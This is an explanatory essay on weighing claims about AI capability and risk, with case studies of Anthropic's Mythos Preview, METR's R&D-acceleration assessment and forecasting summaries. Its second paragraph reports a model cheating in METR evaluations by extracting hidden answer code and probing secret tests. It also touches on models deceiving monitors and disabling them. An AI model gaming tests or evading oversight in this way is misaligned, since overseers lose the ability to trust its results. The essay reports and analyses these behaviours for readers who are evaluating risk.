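Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that a system able to overpower humanity will exist by a certain date, a 10 percent chance that such a system would try, and a 50 percent chance that nobody could stop it. The risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 percent. If faster progress doubles the first probability alone, the risk doubles to 2 percent. If better training and monitoring also halve the other two, the risk falls to 0.5 percent. But a more capable system may be better at deceiving its monitors, in which case all three probabilities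 would rise together.

Evidence about behaviour helps with the second condition, and evaluators sometimes find it while looking for something else. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to discover the contents of a secret set of tests. The cheating made the model's time horizon hard to calculate because the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. But the cheating is more informative about danger than the time horizon would have been, because it shows a capable system ignoring limits it was supposed to respect.

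Cheating on a test is still very different from harming people. METR notes that a model's instructions can affect how often it cheats, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary. More useful evidence would come from testing whether models behave the same way when they have no sign that anyone is watching, and whether they cheat less or more as they become more capable.

Safeguards need their own tests. Outside experts could plant misbehaviour in a company's systems and record how often its monitors catch it, or try to make a model help with an attack it is supposed to refuse. They could also check whether staff can halt thousands of running agents quickly enough to limit harm. If a company published these results for each new model, outsiders could see whether its safeguards were improving as fast as its models' time horizons were growing.

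## How to tell promotion from real change

Most people cannot test an AI model themselves, so they have to judge what others say about it. Warnings and boasts often include the same claim about what a system can do, and a reader can check that claim the same way in both cases.

1. Write the claim so that it could prove false. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, a paper on hype among AI researchers, quotes Elon Musk's statement in 2015 that self-driving was "almost...a solved problem". Musk named no road, accident rate or year, so nobody could show that he was wrong. His later promise that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 was a better claim, because it could fail, and did.
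2. Say which quantity the claim concerns. A test score, a researcher's working speed, a company's rate of progress and the danger to the public are different things. Thais objects, for example, to writing that a model understands language when it has only scored well on a multiple-choice test.
3. Find out what people forecast beforehand. If informed people already expected a result, it gives them little reason to change their minds, however impressive it looks.
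4. Look for a measurement by someone with no stake in the answer. Baidu, a Chinese technology company, cheated on a well-known image-recognition test so that it could advertise better results, Thais notes. Ask who chose the test, who could block publication and whether a stranger could repeat it.
5. Ask what the speaker gains or gives up by making the claim. A warning that costs the speaker a job or a sale is better evidence than one that brings in customers.
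6. Trace whether many voices share one source. Follow the links in each article back to where they end, and look for the same figure or the same quotation.
7. Set a date to check. Write down the claim, how likely it seems now, and the day by which there should be an answer.

### Likelihood ratios

These steps show which evidence is good, but not how far it should change anyone's mind. A likelihood ratio measures that by dividing the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 shouldn't change anyone's mind, because it is equally likely either way.

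The arithmetic is easiest with odds. A probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, since for every case in which the claim is true there are four in which it is false. The rule is:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company warns that its unreleased model can take over a typical hospital's computer network without human help. Suppose also that 1,000 companies have each just finished a model, and 200 of those models have this ability. A reader who knows nothing else should start with a 20 percent chance that the company's model has it.

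Suppose a company with such a model would raise the alarm 60 percent of the time, and a company without one would do so 30 percent of the time, because alarms also attract reporters and customers. The alarm is then twice as likely if the claim is true. Of the 1,000 companies, 120 raise a true alarm and 240 raise a false one, so the probability that a given alarm is true is 120 in 360, or 33 percent.

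An outside laboratory with nothing to gain now tests the models. It confirms the ability in 70 percent of the models that have it and mistakenly in 10 percent of those that don't, a ratio of 7 to 1. That leaves 84 true alarms and 24 false ones, so the probability that a confirmed model has the ability rises to 78 percent.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
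| None yet | | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| The company's own alarm | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| An independent test that confirms it | 7 | 7 to 2 | 78% |
| The same test, if it fails to confirm it | 1/3 | 1 to 6 | 14% |

The last row replaces the one above it. A failed test should leave the reader less convinced than before the company spoke.

In real cases these ratios are guesses, so it helps to try others. If the alarm were only 1.2 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, belief after a successful test would still reach 68 percent. If the test were poor, with a ratio of 1.5, belief would reach only 43 percent. Finding out how good the test was is therefore usually a better use of time than investigating the company's motives.

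If ten newspapers report the company's warning, their articles add almost no evidence beyond the press release, because newspapers will report the warning whether or not it is true. Each article therefore has a ratio of about 1. A reader who mistakenly gave each one a ratio of 2 would multiply the odds by 2 ten times, or by 1,024, and end up more than 99 percent sure. If one reporter had asked an outside engineer to try the model, that article would count as separate evidence.

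The same rule applies to experts. Five professors' opinions of a model are closer to one piece of evidence than five if they are all based on the same company blog. They count as five if each professor has examined the model, though they are not quite independent if all five used the same test.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.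 Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their software first.

Many people suspected that the Mythos announcement was a stunt. Project Glasswing offered Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the widely used data-transfer program curl, access to Mythos, but he never received it and relied on a report of a scan that someone else ran for him. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he called the announcement "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who disliked hearing about a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. Some people who had spread the alarm also had doubts. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been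 overstated?*, Wiblin responded to complaints about an explainer video that 80,000 Hours had posted within days of the announcement, and put himself at "50/50" on the question.

Anthropic's sentence contains two claims, one about finding flaws and one about exploiting them. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the other. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, assessed the claims separately and reached a different conclusion about each.

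Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws, and drew a line through the scores of earlier models since early 2025. The line shows what an informed person would have expected by April. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Epoch AI had no stake in Anthropic's sales, but it did not run most of the tests itself. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests, one of which Anthropic had built and scored. Another came from the AI Security Institute, part of the British government, and its results are harder to dismiss. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished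 it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

The institute cautioned that its simulated networks had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results apply to small, badly protected systems. In these tests the model also failed to complete a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment. But Epoch AI notes that the institute later reported three successes in ten attempts by the version that Anthropic had given its partners. Two versions of Mythos Preview existed, and the earlier one was about as good as GPT-5.5, so some people who argued in April and May over whether the model was special were discussing different versions.

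It is harder to judge how much models have improved at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. But the partners had also started searching much harder, with $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The start-up AISLE said that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used as examples.

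curl was a useful natural test, because its maintainers had already searched it with several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that it was very good at finding flaws but that its predecessors had been too, and that its practical advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. To settle the question, someone would have to give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget.

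Postponing sales of its best product was a real cost to Anthropic, but the company also gained worldwide publicity and a close working relationship with some of the largest companies in the world. The delay was also short. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking with it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out the contrast with April, when no existing safeguards had been good enough.

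That contrast fits the marketing theory, but Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell such models widely once it had built safeguards, and that it would test the safeguards first on a less dangerous model. An early release is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith, though it would be stronger if the safeguards had turned out to be flimsy.

In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, called the model's skill at exploitation "one of our primary motivations" for the restricted release. Outside evidence supports this half of the claim best. But the paper appeared six weeks after the announcement, when curl's maintainers had already reported finding little, so the statement may partly be a change of emphasis.

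Anthropic did make some of its claims checkable. It promised to report publicly within 90 days, and had published figures from its partners by early June. For unrepaired flaws, it posted cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. Once Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can use them with the hashes to confirm that the flaws were real and that Anthropic knew of them in April, but not how much human help the model had in finding them.

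Stenberg may be right that this was a successful piece of marketing. It was also an accurate warning about exploitation.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company gave it internal test scores, training data and about fifteen interviews with staff. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

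METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. METR could still report its main conclusions and say where they depended on withheld material.

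The public evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence that its speed roughly doubled. In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and every alternative analysis METR tried also showed a speedup. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. With other companies' models included, the estimate was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

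The third part is that AI caused most of the increase. METR put AI's share at about 80 percent and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. The public has to rely mainly on METR for the rest of this judgement. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. The same difficulty had come up when Anthropic credited human research for the leap in ability that came with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company's admission that this was the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly".

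Several much larger figures circulated at the same time and are easy to confuse with METR's. Anthropic had reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, pointed out that merging eight times as much code does not mean doing eight times as much research, though he argued that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled what a researcher could do. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this result as very loose evidence.

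A twelvefold gain for each researcher and a doubling of progress could both be true. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how. A model's abilities depend on how much computing power goes into training and how efficiently the software uses it. If the growth of computing power has not accelerated, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better software takes people's work and also computing power for experiments. In the simplest economic model, the two matter equally:

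rate of improvement ∝ √(work × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find as research speeds up, and arrives at about tenfold, which she calls very uncertain. A different assumption about the importance of experiments would change the answer a lot, so its closeness to the staff's own figure may be a coincidence.

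Earlier forecasts suggest that the report contained real news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, judged that METR's figures put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*, their earlier scenario for very fast progress. All of them now expect AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the laboratories had been saying much the same for months.

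These reactions, which appeared within five days of the report, all drew on METR's assessment. A reader who saw them one after another might have mistaken them for additional evidence. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the project and had not seen the hidden evidence. Her reasoning is worth reading for what the finding would imply, but it adds almost nothing to the probability that the finding is correct.

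METR was independent of Anthropic, but not completely. It took no payment from the company but accepted free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had also been willing to criticise the company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

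Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit a simple theory of hype. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". A firm that wanted only to impress investors would have rounded up. But Anthropic also had a reason to round down, since its safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

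METR's judgement deserves more weight than Anthropic's word but less than a test that anyone could repeat. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. A second evaluator could review the same material under a confidentiality agreement and report whether it agreed. Congress could also demand the full report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested. Anyone else can write down a prediction, for instance that the same composite score will rise at least 1.5 times as fast between October 2026 and October 2027 as it did before October 2025.

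### What summaries leave out

Most people heard about METR's work from a short news item. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That is a fair one-line summary, but it omits the words "well-specified tasks", which define what METR estimated. The gain applies to work that can be checked by a computer or against a clear rule. Without those words, readers would naturally think of AI in general, including the jobs it still does poorly.

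A researcher's own summary can mislead as well. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from a round of its expert panel. One question was about ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' predictions with a score superforecasters set in 2024. On its blog, the institute called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on AI forecasting. Their median answer was that AI would beat that score by 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2033 for the public.

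Good Judgment, the forecasters' firm, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, which compares the blog post with the full report. In that report, many superforecasters had explained that an early win for AI would not mean much. Many of the questions are about weather, sport and financial data, where a computer has an advantage. The human score has not been updated since 2024 and comes from different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. The institute also tests several AI systems every two weeks, and one participant wrote that, with enough attempts, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

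Repeated testing can produce an AI win by luck. Suppose that AI systems are still a little worse than the best people, and that in each fortnightly round there is a 5 percent chance that one of the systems beats the mark by luck. Over 26 rounds, the chance of at least one lucky win is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74 percent. A headline announcing the win would be accurate, but it would be very weak evidence that AI had caught up with the best people.

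So the superforecasters had given an early date for an event they thought unimportant, and the blog post made them sound enthusiastic. Good Judgment overstates its case slightly, because the institute's paragraph did say that the event's significance "is debated". Good Judgment also has a commercial interest, since it sells its superforecasters' predictions and doesn't want customers to think a computer could replace them. But that interest hardly matters here, because anyone can check the complaint by reading the two documents.

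Summaries tend to drop the exact wording of the question, the range around the main figure, and the reasons people gave. Readers can look for these in the original, which often takes ten minutes. In METR's assessment, they would have found that "twice as quickly" meant probably about twice, possibly 1.3 or 3 times, on tasks with clear answers.

### Where the procedure fails

Looking for measurements helps only if the measurements work. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on several of the tests that people first used to compare them, which made a large gap look small. When a model can complete nearly every task in a test, the estimate of its ability can also be very imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. People could have quoted that result to argue either that progress had stalled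 or that it had sped up dramatically.

Benchmarks can fail in the other direction if the answers leak. A model that saw the questions during training may remember them, in which case a high score shows only memorization. The wording of the questions can also reveal the answers. Thais describes a study in which BERT, an early language model, did well on a test of reasoning about arguments by picking up accidental patterns in the wording. The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check the test for mistakes and have to trust whoever wrote it.

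An evaluator that depends on a company for access may, without being dishonest, choose a milder word or not ask for a document that it expects the company to refuse. METR states on its website that AI companies have given it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. It has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. In METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject, so the public knows only that the check did not take place.

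Readers can partly correct for this by considering which conclusions the pressure favors. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to be gentle, so its criticisms deserve more trust than its praise. The correction is harder when the company's preference is unclear. Anthropic, for example, might welcome a finding of rapid progress because it could attract investors, but dislike it because it could concern regulators.

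Dated forecasts are a poor way to test claims about rare disasters. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher who backed Jacob Coxon put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. If that happened, nobody would be left to check the forecast, and ten safe years would be only weak evidence against it. A person who began by thinking a risk of exactly 10 percent and no risk at all were equally likely would, after a safe decade, still give the 10 percent claim a probability of 47 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, because a safe decade had a probability of 90 percent under the first claim and 100 percent under the second.

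The best substitute is to ask what else should happen sooner if the danger is real. Someone who expects AI to escape human control might predict that models will disable their monitors in tests by a certain year, or that staff will catch a smaller share of such attempts over time. People who disagree about extinction can often agree on predictions like these. But how these smaller events bear on the larger danger is itself disputed. As the forecasting tournament suggested, a good record on short-range questions gives forecasters only limited authority on long-range risk.

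The question of what a speaker gains is the easiest to misuse. Knowing who paid for a claim can lower the likelihood ratio of the speaker's word to 1, if the speaker would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. Hearing the claim should then leave the reader's belief unchanged. Only evidence that is more likely when the claim is false should lower that belief, and payment alone is rarely such evidence. A reader who concludes that an alarm is false because a grantee raised it makes the same error, in reverse, as one who believes it because ten newspapers printed it.

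A strict rule against funded claims would also exclude much of the evidence sceptics rely on. Open Philanthropy has supported both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Epoch AI found no clear leap in Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws, and the institute published the superforecasters' estimate that the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was well below 1 percent.
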